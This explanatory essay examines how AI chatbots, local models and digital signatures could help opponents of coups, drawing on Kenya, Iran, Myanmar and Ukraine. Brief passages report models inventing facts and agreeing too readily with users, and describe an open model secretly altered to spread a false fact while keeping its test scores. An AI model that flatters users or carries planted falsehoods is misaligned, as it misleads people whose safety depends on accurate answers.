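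The Kenyan newspaper Nation reports that Finance Bill GPT answered more than 50,000 questions within weeks, but the article gives no source for the figure and is openly celebratory. Even if every question had come from a different person, fewer than one Kenyan in a thousand would have used it. A song made with AI from the bill's contents reached more people, with close to a million views according to Pulse Live.

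On 25 June crowds stormed parliament, and the next day President William Ruto announced that he would not sign the bill. Nobody has measured what the chatbots contributed. Kenyans were already angry about the bill, and journalists and volunteers were explaining it too. The chatbots probably helped some people argue against the bill in detail, which is useful in a dispute over taxes.

Global Voices' *How Kenyans are using AI during protests* (2025) cites the firm NENDO's analysis of 25 million posts about the protests. Only 2.8 percent were original, but that is still about 700,000 posts, so protesters weren't short of things to say. Almost 90 percent were reposts, and this repetition also helped the protesters, because someone who sees the same slogan from forty friends learns that all forty have seen it. Forty different messages written by a model would have shown this less clearly.

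### Translating, drafting and presenting

Language models are an obvious choice for translation, but in Kenya people did most of the documented translating. According to Semafor's *Kenyan protesters are using AI in their anti-government fight* (2024), protesters made TikTok videos explaining the bill in local languages, and sign-language interpreters also contributed. Some translations also interpreted the bill, turning its "Eco Levy" into "tax ya kila kitu", a tax on everything, which a literal translation would have missed.

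A model can translate a one-page appeal in seconds, and a native speaker can then check it in a few minutes. This saves the most time when a movement has speakers of each language but no trained translators. But models are weaker in less common languages. Google's TranslateGemma, which the Human Rights Foundation recommends to activists because it can run on their own computers, supports 55 languages. Kenya alone has 68, according to Global Voices. Without someone to check the translation, a movement might not notice that its appeal gives the wrong time.

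Kenyan activists used ChatGPT and similar models to turn the bill's legal language into questions and answers short enough for WhatsApp and text messages. Movements elsewhere have tried AI-generated speakers. *AI for Democracy Movements* (Chenoweth, Cebul and Lian, 2026) mentions AI newsreaders that reported on President Nicolás Maduro's 2024 crackdown in Venezuela, and a chatbot that Belarusians put forward as a fake election candidate to protest against limits on the opposition.

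AI presenters are better suited to reporting the news under a dictatorship than to calling people into the street. The police can't arrest them, but they also take no risk, and Singh thought viewers believe a general who shows his face because doing so is risky.

*The First Mass Protest on Threads*, a 2026 study of Taiwan's Bluebird Movement, notes that AI now lets anyone with a phone make a high-quality picture in seconds at almost no cost. But posting one is no safer than before. In Kenya, abductors tortured Billy Mwangi, a student who had posted an AI-generated satire of Ruto.

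### Reports from the street, newcomers and supplies

During the Kenyan protests, mobile data in Nairobi and two other cities slowed by nearly 40 percent on 25 June 2024. Organizers used Zello, an app that turns phones into walkie-talkies, to tell each other where police were firing tear gas and which routes were safe. In Minneapolis in January 2026, residents tracked immigration agents through a network of groups on Signal. The head of a local nonprofit called Signal the operation's "technological backbone" (Jones, 2026, *Clashes between ICE and protesters come down to the technology*). In both cases people did the reporting and much of the sorting themselves.

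A language model could do much of the work of sorting incoming messages. Suppose 400 messages arrive in ten minutes, and a volunteer needs 15 seconds to read each one and note the place and time. One volunteer would need 100 minutes, so keeping up would take ten volunteers. A model could extract the places and times and group the duplicates in about a minute. But if it got 2 percent of the messages wrong, eight reports would be misleading, and one of those might name the wrong bridge as the place where soldiers had been seen. Somebody would still have to check any report that people were about to act on.

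Social scientists have a similar problem when they use models to classify accounts of past protests. *Navigating the Risks of Using Large Language Models for Text Annotation* (2025) compares models' labels with an expert-coded dataset on whether police were present, how large a protest was and what the protesters did. It warns that the risks are greatest when the model is the main coder rather than an assistant. People at a protest have less time than researchers to check a model's output.

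Answering newcomers is easier because many of them ask the same things. The organizers at the Harvard workshop that Chenoweth, Cebul and Lian describe had used chatbots for outreach, and were surprised that many people responded well even when they knew they weren't talking to a person. The organizers suspected that people liked feeling heard. But on the first night of a coup, most people would ask where to go and when, and organizers can answer them all with one public message. A chatbot would be more useful for unusual questions, such as how someone in a wheelchair can get there when the metro is closed, but only if its information is current.

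*How AI Can Support Democracy Movements* (Chenoweth, 2025) reports that participants in an earlier Harvard workshop suggested AI could help organizers plan escape routes, follow police movements in real time and spot infiltrators. The report gives no example of a movement doing any of this. A tool that wrongly named an infiltrator could also split a group faster than a real infiltrator would. In Kenya, people handled supplies. Motorcycle taxi riders delivered water, medics set up free camps, and more than 34,000 donors gave money for the injured and the families of the dead.

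### Building tools in days

Activists have achieved the most with AI in building software. In the months after January 2026, many began to use agents, AI programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. Most of the teams that built tools for dissidents in 28 hours that January used the coding agent Claude Code. In the United States, a developer named Concepcion relied heavily on AI to build an app that teaches immigrants their rights when immigration officers approach them. Futurism's *Cold Warrior* reports that he lost his university job because of his campaign.

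The Human Rights Foundation's *How AI Agents Are Empowering Human-Rights Defenders* (2026) claims that dissidents can now create complex products in minutes or hours instead of weeks or months, at about a thousandth of the cost. It offers no measurements, and the foundation helped build such a tool and trains activists to use it. The claim is still plausible for a simple website.

Developers don't always need AI to build software quickly. In June 2025 a blogger, Albert Ojwang, died in Kenyan police custody, and within days a developer had released a panic button that sends a protester's location to trusted contacts. The reports don't mention whether the developer used AI. Activists also have to get a new tool onto people's phones and find out whether it is safe, as Bitchat's users learned, and faster coding doesn't shorten either step.

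### What organizers agreed on at Harvard

Chenoweth's research group, the Nonviolent Action Lab, held its two workshops on AI in December 2024 and December 2025. Nineteen activists, researchers and technologists attended the first and 24 attended the second, with ten attending both. These are the views of a small, interested group, but some of them had organized against governments themselves.

The first workshop found that movements had been slow to adopt AI. Some activists couldn't get access to the tools or distrusted them, and others objected to their environmental impact or to the companies behind them. Chenoweth had also been slow to adopt AI. In an April 2025 talk, Chenoweth recalled jokingly telling a research assistant to ask ChatGPT how AI could support democracy movements, and said the answer started a discussion among the whole group.

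By the second workshop, most participants thought that refusing to use AI would leave movements further behind their opponents. They agreed that people should keep responsibility for strategy, judgment and values, while AI gathers information, cleans data, drafts, summarizes and helps with outreach. A model may lack information about local circumstances, and activists who follow its advice can die. Chenoweth and colleagues add that models often invent facts and tend to agree with the user, so a chatbot may too readily agree with an organizer who hopes that soldiers won't shoot.

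Charter 97's *The Times* (2025), a summary of a report in the London newspaper, presents Sushila Karki as ChatGPT's choice for prime minister of Nepal in September 2025. ChatGPT had first suggested four other candidates to protesters on an online forum. It may have shaped the early shortlist, but people chose Karki in Discord votes, which Real Instituto Elcano's *Nepal elects its first female prime minister on Discord* also describes.

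The participants disagreed about whether AI would weaken the personal ties that movements depend on. Some hoped it would take over routine work, giving organizers more time with people, and summarize what canvassers hear so that groups could respond better. Others worried that newcomers would lose the routine work that teaches them to organize. Tufekci's account of the March on Washington supports this concern, because arranging buses and food taught groups to make decisions together. But few people learn much from other routine tasks, such as typing up a list of phone numbers.

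This matters for speed, though with a long delay, because movements need years to build the ability to call a strike within hours, as Burkina Faso's unions did. If AI makes a movement more efficient this year but leaves it with fewer experienced organizers in ten years, the movement may respond more slowly to a coup then. Nobody has data on this yet. The lab planned its first rigorous evaluation of promising tools for the autumn and winter of 2026.

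### Persuasion works for either side

In experiments, researchers have found that talking to a chatbot can shift people's political opinions. Chenoweth and colleagues describe how a movement's chatbot might adapt a call to action to each person's replies, then follow up to encourage them to do what they planned. They also note that authoritarian governments are already using AI in their own persuasion, including disinformation.

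Consolidators could use the same chatbots, since a model can argue for either side. The side that can reach more people then has the advantage. Suppose the model wins over 5 percent of the people it talks to, whichever side it argues for. If a shutdown limits the opposition to reaching 20,000 people while the consolidators can reach two million, the opposition gains 1,000 supporters and the consolidators gain 100,000.

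The opposition also has a harder job of persuasion, because it needs people to walk towards soldiers, while consolidators mostly need them to stay at home. Private conversations with a chatbot do little to create common knowledge, and better arguments may add very little where people already oppose the coup and are waiting to see whether others will act.

Movements can also use AI to test arguments before they publish them. In Brazil, the organization Fogo Cruzado is working with a British group to test messages meant to reduce public support for police violence in poor neighbourhoods, according to *New tech, new rules* (Davidson, 2026). Such testing suits a long campaign, but there would be no time for it on the night of a coup.

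### Wrong answers, stored plans and cheap messages

A chatbot's answer can be wrong because the model made something up or because its information is out of date. Kenya's government dropped parts of the finance bill on 18 June 2024, five days after Finance Bill GPT appeared. A chatbot that had only the original text would have kept warning people about taxes the government had already abandoned. Ndemo updated his chatbot with a parliamentary committee's report on the bill. After a coup, new decrees may come every few hours, and a chatbot that searches the web may find mostly what the consolidators have published.

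Such errors can get people hurt. Kenyan protesters compiled databases of politicians' businesses, and some of those businesses faced boycotts and attacks. If a model wrongly added a shop to such a list, a crowd might attack someone with no connection to the government.

Chatbot providers are another risk, because they can usually read what users type, and the authorities can compel American companies to hand over data. An organizer who asks a chatbot to improve a strike plan might therefore expose it to the provider and the authorities. The Human Rights Foundation offers activists an alternative that runs the model inside a protected part of a computer, which the company operating the machine is not supposed to be able to read.

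Collecting everything in one place is still dangerous. The foundation also promotes an "organizational brain", an AI system that receives transcripts of staff meetings, weekly updates and internal messages, and answers leaders' questions about them. It would save a group of twenty people a lot of time on reports to donors. But Hong Kong's protesters routinely deleted messages, and activists there now work through small, short-lived groups, according to Davidson. An archive of every meeting would give the police the kind of records those activists try not to keep.

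AI can also make it harder for an opposition to show how many people support it. In 2024 Kenyans collected the phone numbers of members of parliament and sent them thousands of identical messages against the bill. Some legislators' phone batteries ran flat in under 15 minutes. The messages mattered because many people had evidently bothered to send them. If one person with a language model can write 5,000 different letters in an afternoon, a legislator who receives that many can't tell whether they came from 5,000 voters or one, and may ignore the genuine letters too.

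Governments can use the same doubt to punish people who organize real message campaigns. In 2025 Kenyan police arrested Rose Njeri, a software developer whose website let people email parliament's finance committee about that year's bill in a few clicks. She denied that she had built it to spam the government, and a court threw out the charges. A crowd in a square is harder to dismiss as fake, so physical turnout may matter more to undecided officers when messages are easy to mass-produce.

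### Which jobs hold up the first night?

A language model would have saved the opposition in Seoul very little time, because writing was not the slow step. In 1961, a model could have helped de Gaulle draft his speech to the conscripts in Algeria faster, but it could not have shortened his delay in deciding to give it.

In a country with many languages, fast translation could matter on the first night of a seizure of power. Suppose an opposition party needs its appeal in ten languages and would take three hours to find translators after midnight, but a model cuts this to half an hour, including checks. If those seizing power need twelve hours to secure the capital, the two and a half hours saved are about a fifth of that time. The gain is smaller if most people in the capital share a language, because the outcome usually depends first on the capital.

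Language models could also help early by sorting reports, because people join when they learn that others have joined, and by answering officials' legal questions. A police commander who receives an odd order at 11 p.m. may not be able to reach a lawyer, but he could ask a chatbot what the constitution says about it. Nobody has documented this, and the answer might be wrong. The chatbot also wouldn't tell him whether other commanders would refuse, which Singh thinks he most wants to know.

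If the consolidators survive the first days, their opponents have to keep paying strikers, finding lawyers for people under arrest, training replacement leaders and explaining themselves to foreign governments, week after week. Models can help with most of this work, especially in groups with few staff. They can't settle whether the movement should negotiate, a decision that Tufekci found quickly formed movements struggle to make.

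Groups that prepare could get some of the later gains on the first night. A union could use a model to draft an appeal against a coup, translate it into every language its members speak and write instructions for each workplace, then have lawyers and native speakers check everything months in advance. Organizations could always do this without a model, but few spend weeks preparing for a coup that may never come, and more might if the preparation took an afternoon.

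## Would opponents still have AI after a cutoff?

Most people use a hosted model, which runs in a company's data centre and is reached over the internet. Opponents of a seizure of power could lose access if the authorities cut the network, or if the company stopped serving their country or closed their accounts. A government could also order the company or local internet providers to block the service. The alternative is a local model, which runs on the user's own computer or phone and needs no connection once downloaded.

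### How a hosted model can disappear

When Iran cut the internet on 8 January 2026, people there lost access to hosted AI models. The authorities also shut down the domestic network and mobile and landline phone service, according to Filterwatch's *Resilience Amid Isolation in Iran's 2026 Shutdown* (2026). Text messaging returned after about a week. On 17 January some mobile customers could use Google Search again, but Gmail and Google's video calls still didn't work.

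Chatbots may also have come back early. AI-Radar's *Internet Blackout in Iran and Local Alternatives* and an anonymous blogger, voidr3aper-anon, both list ChatGPT and the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek among the few foreign services that worked in Iran in January. The evidence is weak because AI-Radar cites no source and OpenAI has long left Iran off its list of supported countries. Even if the chatbots did work, the government could have blocked them again at any time.

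The second shutdown, that spring, was no easier, and approved foreign services kept failing, according to Filterwatch's *Wartime Digital Isolation* (2026). Index on Censorship's *Offline by decree* (2026) reports that the authorities warned people they could be prosecuted for "collaborating with the enemy" for even trying to reach the global internet. Senior officials, however, had SIM cards with access to the global internet, according to OPB's *Iranians are back online after a monthslong shutdown but face heavy restrictions* (2026). A shutdown like this cuts off a government's opponents from the newest models while its officials keep their access.

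Even a poor satellite link can restore access to a hosted model. A 300-word answer is about two kilobytes of text, while a minute of video takes several megabytes, so a jammed Starlink connection that can't carry a live stream might still carry a chatbot's answers.

Companies also choose whom they serve. In July 2024 OpenAI began blocking developers' traffic from China and other countries it didn't support. Its October 2025 usage rules banned political campaigning and lobbying. Anthropic, which makes Claude, had a general ban until September 2025, when it narrowed the ban to deceptive or disruptive uses and the targeting of voters. Urging people to come out and defend a parliament against soldiers is probably not what either company meant by campaigning, but an automated filter might flag it, and nobody would have time to appeal on the night of a coup.

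Users can also lose a tool for purely commercial reasons. The Human Rights Foundation reports that in January 2026 Anthropic stopped outside apps, including the coding agent OpenCode, from running on Claude Code subscriptions. OpenAI then offered OpenCode's users a replacement. Chenoweth and colleagues report that organizers at the second Harvard workshop wanted movements to own or control their AI infrastructure as much as possible.

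In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and the company blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks. The dispute was about privacy, but a leader attempting a self-coup could misuse the same kind of power. He could also order internet providers to block the site, as Nepal did with social networks, which would not require the company's cooperation.

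### Fitting a model into a laptop

Anyone can copy an open-weight model, because its developer has published its parameters, the numbers it learned in training. To run the model at a useful speed, a computer has to hold these numbers in memory. The memory needed, in gigabytes, is roughly the number of parameters in billions times the bits used to store each one, divided by 8. Developers usually publish parameters at 16 bits. People who run models at home often round them to about 4 bits, which cuts the memory needed to a quarter and makes the answers slightly worse. At 4 bits, a model with 8 billion parameters takes about 4 GB, one with 70 billion about 35 GB, and one with a trillion about 500 GB.

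In practice the files are a little larger. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026), an article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, gives 15 GB for a model with 27 billion parameters, where the formula gives 13.5. DeepSeek V4 Flash has 284 billion parameters and would need 142 GB at 4 bits, more than the 128 GB of memory in the best-equipped MacBook. A programmer shrank it to 80.8 GB by rounding more aggressively, storing most of the parameters at about 2 bits and using 8 bits for the ones most sensitive to rounding.

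A model also needs working memory, and longer texts require more of it. The laptops in the article answered 30 to 50 percent more slowly once the text passed about 10,000 tokens, or roughly 7,500 English words. Kenya's 132-page finance bill would strain such a machine, so the software would have to find the relevant passages and give the model only those.

Speed depends on how much data the computer reads from memory for each token. A 70-billion-parameter model stored at 4 bits per parameter needs about 40 GB read per token. If the memory delivers 546 GB a second, the model can't produce more than about 14 tokens a second, and the real figure is 8 to 12, according to the article. Many newer models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token (13 billion of the 284 billion in DeepSeek V4 Flash), so they can be large and still fast.

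Phones have room only for small models. Willison (2025), a software developer, quotes a journalist whose old iPhone 12 ran a one-billion-parameter model that constantly made things up. By April 2026, according to the investor Tunguz, Google's Gemma 4 E4B ran on a phone and matched GPT-4o, a leading model from May 2024, on one coding test.

Laptops do better, but the amount of memory matters a great deal. *Survival LLM*, the website of a free offline assistant, lists the model the program installs on each kind of computer and each model's score on 22 questions about blackouts and first aid.

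| Computer | Model | Download | Right answers out of 22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mac or PC with 16–31 GB of memory | Granite 4.2 8B | 6 GB | 14 |
| Windows PC with 32 GB or more | Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 25 GB | 19 |
| Mac with 32–96 GB | Qwen3.8 27B | 18 GB | 21 |
| Mac with 128 GB or more | Nemotron 3.5 Super | 80 GB | 21 |

Tom's Guide's *I found a free AI chatbot that works without Wi-Fi* notes that the developer ran this test himself, on an earlier version of the program's library. With so few questions, the difference between 19 and 21 could be due to chance. But the smallest model, which most people with an ordinary laptop would have, got more than a third of the answers wrong.

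### How far behind the newest models?

Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on an index that the research organization Epoch AI compiles from many tests. The lag was about three months in October 2025. It is longer for some skills, including cyber capabilities, where Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at six to seven months as of October 2026.

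Public tests probably make open models look better than they are, because developers can tune models to the tests. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that open models lag by four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones. Part of the larger lag may come from the testing, because some companies that host open models for testers run them badly.

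These figures don't describe what a protester could run at home. Kimi K2.6, one of the strongest open-weight models in Epoch's data, has about a trillion parameters and needs around 500 GB of memory. In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that a single gaming graphics card costing under $2,500 could run models as good as the best of 6 to 12 months earlier. It said the real lag may be somewhat longer, because small models are more likely to be tuned to particular tests. For phones, Tunguz's comparison suggests a lag of nearly two years, but it uses only one coding test.

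These lags matter more for some tasks than others. A model that is a year or two old can translate a one-page appeal between widely spoken languages about as well as a new one. A six-month lag would matter much more to someone looking for security flaws in an app that thousands of protesters are using. The cost of hardware may be a bigger obstacle than the lag, because many people in the countries where coups are most common own a cheap phone and no laptop.

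A union or university could get around this by running a larger model on a computer in its office. People could use it from their phones over the office Wi-Fi, without an internet connection. But soldiers could seize the computer or cut its power.

### What works without a connection

Translation models such as TranslateGemma and speech-recognition models such as OpenAI's Whisper work offline. During a blackout, a person with a battery radio and a laptop could record a foreign news broadcast, transcribe it, translate it and print it as a leaflet. Muscovites spread news from foreign radio in 1991 without these tools, but they needed listeners who understood the broadcasts.

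OpenCode can also work with a local model, so a programmer could keep repairing a movement's software after losing access to Claude or ChatGPT. He would still have to get the repaired version onto other people's phones.

An offline model can be useful for legal questions if someone has loaded the right documents in advance. Survival LLM searches documents that users add and shows the passage behind each answer. A civil servants' union could load the constitution, the rules on unlawful orders and its lawyers' instructions. A police officer could then ask whether an order to close parliament was legal and read the relevant article in a copy that the people seizing power can't change.

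Reference works are often a safer source of facts than a local model. Willison compares a local model to "a weird, condensed, faulty version of Wikipedia", and the text of the whole English Wikipedia takes up 13.82 GB, less than some mid-sized models. Survival LLM combines a model with a library of about 930,000 Wikipedia articles.

On the first night of a coup, people most need to know what happened that day, such as whether soldiers hold the bridge or parliament has voted. A local model doesn't have that information and may give a made-up answer if asked. It can sort and summarize reports, but people have to collect them first, over mesh messaging or on foot.

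### Downloads and batteries

All of this has to be on the computer before the cutoff. A product designer in Iran writes in *Disconnected in Iran* that GitHub and cloud services became inaccessible during the January blackout. Throttling could be nearly as effective, since a 6 GB model takes about 80 minutes to download at 10 megabits a second but more than a day at half a megabit.

A government could also target the websites that host the files, for example by sending Hugging Face an order like the one India sent GitHub over Bitchat. But by then thousands of people may have copies, and any of them can pass a model on by USB stick in minutes. Iranians already share other software this way. Filterwatch cites a survey about the June 2025 shutdown in which 76 percent of respondents said they had helped others, from recommending tools to setting them up.

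Electricity is the next limit. The developer of Survival LLM measured a MacBook Pro drawing about 100 watts while answering and estimates that a full battery is enough for 100 to 300 questions, which would last a family for days. But a group using the laptop to sort street reports without a break would drain even the largest laptop battery, about 100 watt-hours, in about an hour.

### Bad copies, slanted answers and seized laptops

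A model copied from a stranger may have been altered. In 2023 the company Mithril Security modified an open model to name Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the moon, then uploaded it under a name that closely resembled the real developer's. The model's score on a standard test barely changed. An agent of the consolidators could likewise make a model give a false number for an emergency legal line. Users can detect such changes by comparing the file's checksum, a short code computed from its contents, with the one the developer published. This takes a minute online, but after a cutoff users would need to have saved the published checksum beforehand.

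A genuine copy of a model can also be slanted. Many of the strongest open-weight models come from China, where the law requires AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and DeepSeek's chatbot is known for refusing to discuss the 1989 Tiananmen massacre. This would matter more to a Chinese dissident than to someone resisting a coup in West Africa, but a model trained to avoid criticism of one government might also refuse to draft an appeal against another. Propaganda can also affect Western models. The Human Rights Foundation reports that a Russian network publishes tens of thousands of false articles, and that leading models often repeat their claims. Before relying on a model, a group could test it by asking for an appeal against a coup.

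Running a model locally keeps questions from the provider, but police who seize an unlocked laptop can still read whatever the program has saved. Encrypting the disk helps only while the computer is switched off or the owner refuses to give up the password, and refusing may be dangerous. The software could also attract suspicion at a checkpoint, as a VPN already does in Iran.

### Has anyone used one in a shutdown?

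There seems to be no first-hand account of protesters using a local model during a shutdown. AI-Radar calls two small models, Gemma3 12B and Qwen3 8B, a valuable resource in Iran's January blackout, but it names nobody who used them. The Human Rights Foundation published a video in which its technical lead teaches Win Ko Ko Aung, an exiled Burmese activist, to run a model on his own computer, but this was training, not use during a shutdown. Some people may have used local models in a blackout without saying so, because describing how they did it could put them in danger.

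Protesters have used hosted models to prepare for a cutoff, however. Nigam Mishra, a 22-year-old software entrepreneur in India, found Bitchat through ChatGPT in July 2026, according to CNA's *Preparing for disruption*. He tried the app with a few people and then recommended it in an Instagram video, which spread quickly among people heading to the protest in Delhi. Volunteers there also shared checklists of things to bring or download, including power banks, offline maps and messaging apps, but CNA mentions no language model among them.

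## How can people tell that a leader's call to resist is real?

A satellite link or a mesh app can deliver an appeal, but the people who receive it still have to decide whether to believe it. When conscripts in Algeria acted on de Gaulle's speech and crowds in Turkey acted on Erdoğan's video call, they had little reason to suspect that a machine had made the voice. Now anyone can make a fairly convincing copy of a president's voice in minutes.

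A call to resist tells people where to go and when, and it can create common knowledge. Doubt can destroy that common knowledge even among people who believe the call themselves. Suppose each of 20,000 people would go to a square if they expected at least 10,000 others to come. All of them believe the call, but each guesses that two-thirds of the others think it's fake. Each then expects fewer than 7,000 people and stays at home. So people need to know that others accept a call, as well as being able to check it themselves.

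### The letter in Aung San Suu Kyi's name

Aung San Suu Kyi, Myanmar's civilian leader, expected a coup and prepared for it. Win Htein, a senior figure in her party, the National League for Democracy, said he received a letter from her on 29 January 2021, according to Radio Free Asia's *Aung San Suu Kyi Urges Protests to Reject Myanmar Military Coup* (2021). The letter, which urged people to protest against the coup, appeared on the Facebook page of the party chair's office just after noon on 1 February, hours after soldiers had detained her. Most phone and internet services had gone down that morning and were not fully back until after 3 p.m., according to Global Voices' *Coup and resistance in Myanmar* (2021).

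Readers had little evidence of whether the letter was real. Malay Mail (2021) reported that it had her name on it but not her signature, and that Reuters could not immediately reach party officials. Win Htein had added a handwritten note swearing on his life that the message came from her. Coconuts, a Southeast Asian news site, described widespread, unsupported speculation on social media that the letter was fake or that someone had forced her to write it. The note could not settle the question, because anyone able to forge the letter could also forge the note.

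Win Htein gave people better evidence that the letter was real. He met journalists in the capital that morning and told them they were lucky to see him, since he expected to be detained too, according to Frontier Myanmar's *The constitution is invalid now*. He also confirmed the letter to Radio Free Asia. The authorities arrested him just after midnight on 5 February, according to Frontier Myanmar's *Key Aung San Suu Kyi aide arrested*, so the best-known person vouching for the letter was no longer available to confirm it.

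It is hard to say how much the doubts mattered. Large crowds did not come out until 7 February, but people had other reasons to wait. Some analysts were advising them to stay off the streets because violence could help the army justify its rule. A call to protest could look like a trap to anyone who shared that fear.

### Seoul and Libreville: doubting what was genuine

In South Korea, people doubted that the seizure of power itself was real. The opposition leader, Lee Jae-myung, was in bed when his wife showed him the president's declaration of martial law on YouTube, and he told her it had to be a deepfake, a recording made or altered with AI (Watson, Wright and colleagues, *South Korean opposition leader thought martial law announcement was ‘a deepfake’*). The governor of the central bank also thought it was a deepfake and assumed that hackers had got into the broadcaster (The Asia Business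 Daily, *Yoon Emergency Martial Law Video, I Thought It Was Deepfake*). *How South Korea’s Democracy Saved Itself* (Draudt-Véjares, 2024) reports that many citizens thought the announcement was fake too, since almost nobody could believe that a modern president would attempt martial law when there was no violence in the country.

The disbelief didn't last, because television and the internet were still working and every outlet was reporting the same thing. Lee set off for parliament within an hour. But if the lawmakers had spent another half hour checking whether the news was true, many would have reached the gates only as soldiers were breaking into the building.

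People usually cite Gabon to show that rumours of deepfakes can start a coup. President Ali Bongo had a stroke in October 2018 and disappeared from public view. On 31 December his government released a video of his New Year's address, in which he moved stiffly, and a political rival was among those who called it a deepfake. A week later soldiers announced a "national restoration council" on state radio, but their coup attempt failed within hours. Forensic analysts found no manipulation in the video, and MIT's *Deepfakes have shaken governments abroad* attributes his appearance to make-up, poor health and cosmetic surgery.

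MIT Technology Review's *The biggest threat of deepfakes isn't the deepfakes themselves* (2019) argues that the mere idea of deepfakes sped up the crisis. *Gabon*, by Internet Without Borders, a digital rights group that took part in an investigation of the video, calls it one of the triggers. But DW quoted the soldiers as saying that the speech had "reinforced doubts" about Bongo's ability to do his job. A genuine video of a sick man would raise the same doubts as a fake one. The government had also given vague and conflicting accounts of his health, so the deepfake rumour was probably a minor cause.

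In August 2023 other soldiers did overthrow Bongo. Fact-Check Ghana's *The Gabon coup* reports that he appealed in a video from house arrest to citizens and to "friends all over the world". People in the capital were celebrating his fall, and nobody rescued him. Proving that a call is genuine helps a leader only if people want that leader back.

### The fake surrender of March 2022

Ukraine's government warned its citizens about a fake video before they saw one. On 2 March 2022, a week into Russia's full-scale invasion, an official communications centre published a post that asked them to imagine President Volodymyr Zelensky surrendering on television and told them that such a video would be fake. IFLScience's *Hacked Ukrainian TV station plays laughably bad Volodymyr Zelenskyy deepfake* quotes the post.

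Two weeks later, on 16 March, hackers put a surrender message in Zelensky's name on the news ticker of the channel Ukraine 24. A fake video with a similar message spread the same day on Telegram, VK and hacked websites. DFRLab's *Russian War Report* (2022) reports that Zelensky quickly filmed a short reply calling it a childish provocation, and the channel confirmed the hack. Ukrainians mocked the fake video's poor picture and sound.

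John Scott-Railton, a researcher at Citizen Lab, which investigates digital attacks, told Fortune (2022) that the fake surrender video wasn't convincing and that Zelensky "could reply fast". In an interview with Euronews (2022), Sam Gregory of the human rights organization Witness recommended that other politicians combine an early warning with a rapid response. The fake was bad, the audience was ready and the president was free to answer, so nobody can tell which of the three defeated the video. People seizing power would try hardest to stop a leader from answering. Even Zelensky's reply didn't convince some Russian commenters, who guessed that he had posted the surrender himself and then changed his mind.

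### What cloning can do in 2026

Forgers now have much better tools, including software that can copy a person's voice from a short recording and use it to speak any text. In January 2023, Microsoft researchers demonstrated a system that needed only three seconds of speech, and any president has hours of it online. Other programs match a speaker's mouth movements to new words, or swap one face for another during a live video call.

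These fakes are also cheap to make and can be long. In January 2024 thousands of voters in New Hampshire received a phone call in which a clone of President Joe Biden's voice urged them not to vote in the primary. The man who made the recording said it took him less than 20 minutes and cost a dollar. Full Fact's *Footage showing Burkina Faso leader is likely deepfake* examined footage of more than 25 minutes that appeared to show Captain Ibrahim Traoré, the country's military ruler, giving a speech. It was almost certainly AI-made. One copy on Facebook had 626,000 likes, though likes don't show how many people believed it.

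People are bad at spotting such recordings. Diel and colleagues (2024) combined the results of 56 papers and found that people recognized fakes about 56 percent of the time, which is not reliably better than guessing. They recognized about 57 percent of fake videos and 62 percent of fake audio. In a 2025 experiment by Barrington, Cooper and Farid, listeners thought a cloned voice belonged to the real speaker about 80 percent of the time, and recognized cloned voices as AI-generated only about 60 percent of the time. People might do better with a leader they have heard for years, but forgers also have more recordings of that leader to copy. Groh and colleagues (2024) found that people judge whether a political speech is real more accurately with sound and picture than from text alone, so a typed statement like Suu Kyi's is the hardest to judge.

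On 20 July 1944 the plotters against Hitler ordered Major Otto Remer's battalion to seal off Berlin's government quarter. Goebbels put Remer on the telephone to Hitler, who asked whether he recognized his voice. Remer did, and turned his men against the plotters. AI can now clone voices, so an officer who got such a call today would be unwise to trust it just because he recognized the voice.

### Showing a face, with a witness beside it

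A leader who is still free can appear live on a channel people already know, next to someone they recognize, and answer questions that nobody could have scripted. A journalist might ask the leader to respond to a decree announced five minutes earlier. Erdoğan's video call with a television presenter came close to this.

On 25 February 2022, amid rumours that he had fled, Zelensky filmed himself at night on a street in Kyiv with his prime minister and other officials and named them one by one. The video was recorded and scripted, but if it had been forged, any of those men could have said he wasn't there, so the forger would have had to impersonate or silence all of them.

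Unscripted questions matter because live video alone no longer proves much. In early 2024, an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong transferred about $25 million after a video meeting with fake versions of his colleagues. Police believed the fraudsters had prepared the footage in advance, in which case an unexpected question might have exposed them. Better tools can now generate answers to such questions during a call, so an interview with a reporter in the same room is stronger evidence than one by video. But a live appearance may reveal the leader's location to soldiers.

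Several outlets can then repeat the call, which makes it more credible if each one checks it separately. If a fake gets past one newsroom's checks one time in five, it gets past three newsrooms that check independently one time in 125. If two of them copy the third, the chance is still one in five. On the day of Myanmar's coup, a reporter who talked to Win Htein added evidence that the letter was real, but a website that reposted it did not.

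### Three signatures out of five

Leaders can also prove authorship with a digital signature, a code computed from a message and a private key. Each private key has a matching public key, which the leader publishes on websites, in newspapers and on membership cards long before any crisis. When the leader issues a call, a program reduces its text to a short fingerprint and uses the private key to compute the signature from it. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the text. If someone changes "10 a.m." to "11 a.m.", the check fails.

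If one leader holds the only signing key, arresting her is enough to silence her, and soldiers who force her to unlock the key can sign whatever they like. Sharing the power to sign reduces both risks. For example, a president, a prime minister, a speaker of parliament, a chief justice and an ambassador to the United Nations could each publish a public key and announce that a call is valid only if three of the five have signed it.

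Five officials could each hold a signing key, with three signatures required for a valid message. If soldiers arrest the president at 2 a.m. and use her key to sign an order telling everyone to stay at home, the programs that check signatures reject it because it has only one. The speaker, the chief justice and the ambassador can then sign a call to gather at parliament at 10 a.m., which the programs accept. If the soldiers also seize the prime minister's key, they are still one signature short, and the other three officials can still sign. A third arrest would let the soldiers forge a call and leave the group unable to issue one. Requiring more signatures would make forgery harder but make the group easier to silence.

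| Signatures required, out of five | Keys soldiers must seize to forge a call | Officials they must stop to silence it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 |

The arrangement helps only if most of the signers are likely to stay free. If soldiers have a 30 percent chance of catching each official independently, they catch three or more about 16 percent of the time. At 60 percent, they catch three or more about 68 percent of the time, so a single signer would be safer. Arrests are rarely independent, because coup plotters work from a list. In Myanmar, soldiers came for Suu Kyi at 4 a.m. and for the president an hour later, according to Myanmar Now's *Aung San Suu Kyi refused Myanmar military order to gag NLD* (2022). The signers should therefore live in different places, with at least one abroad.

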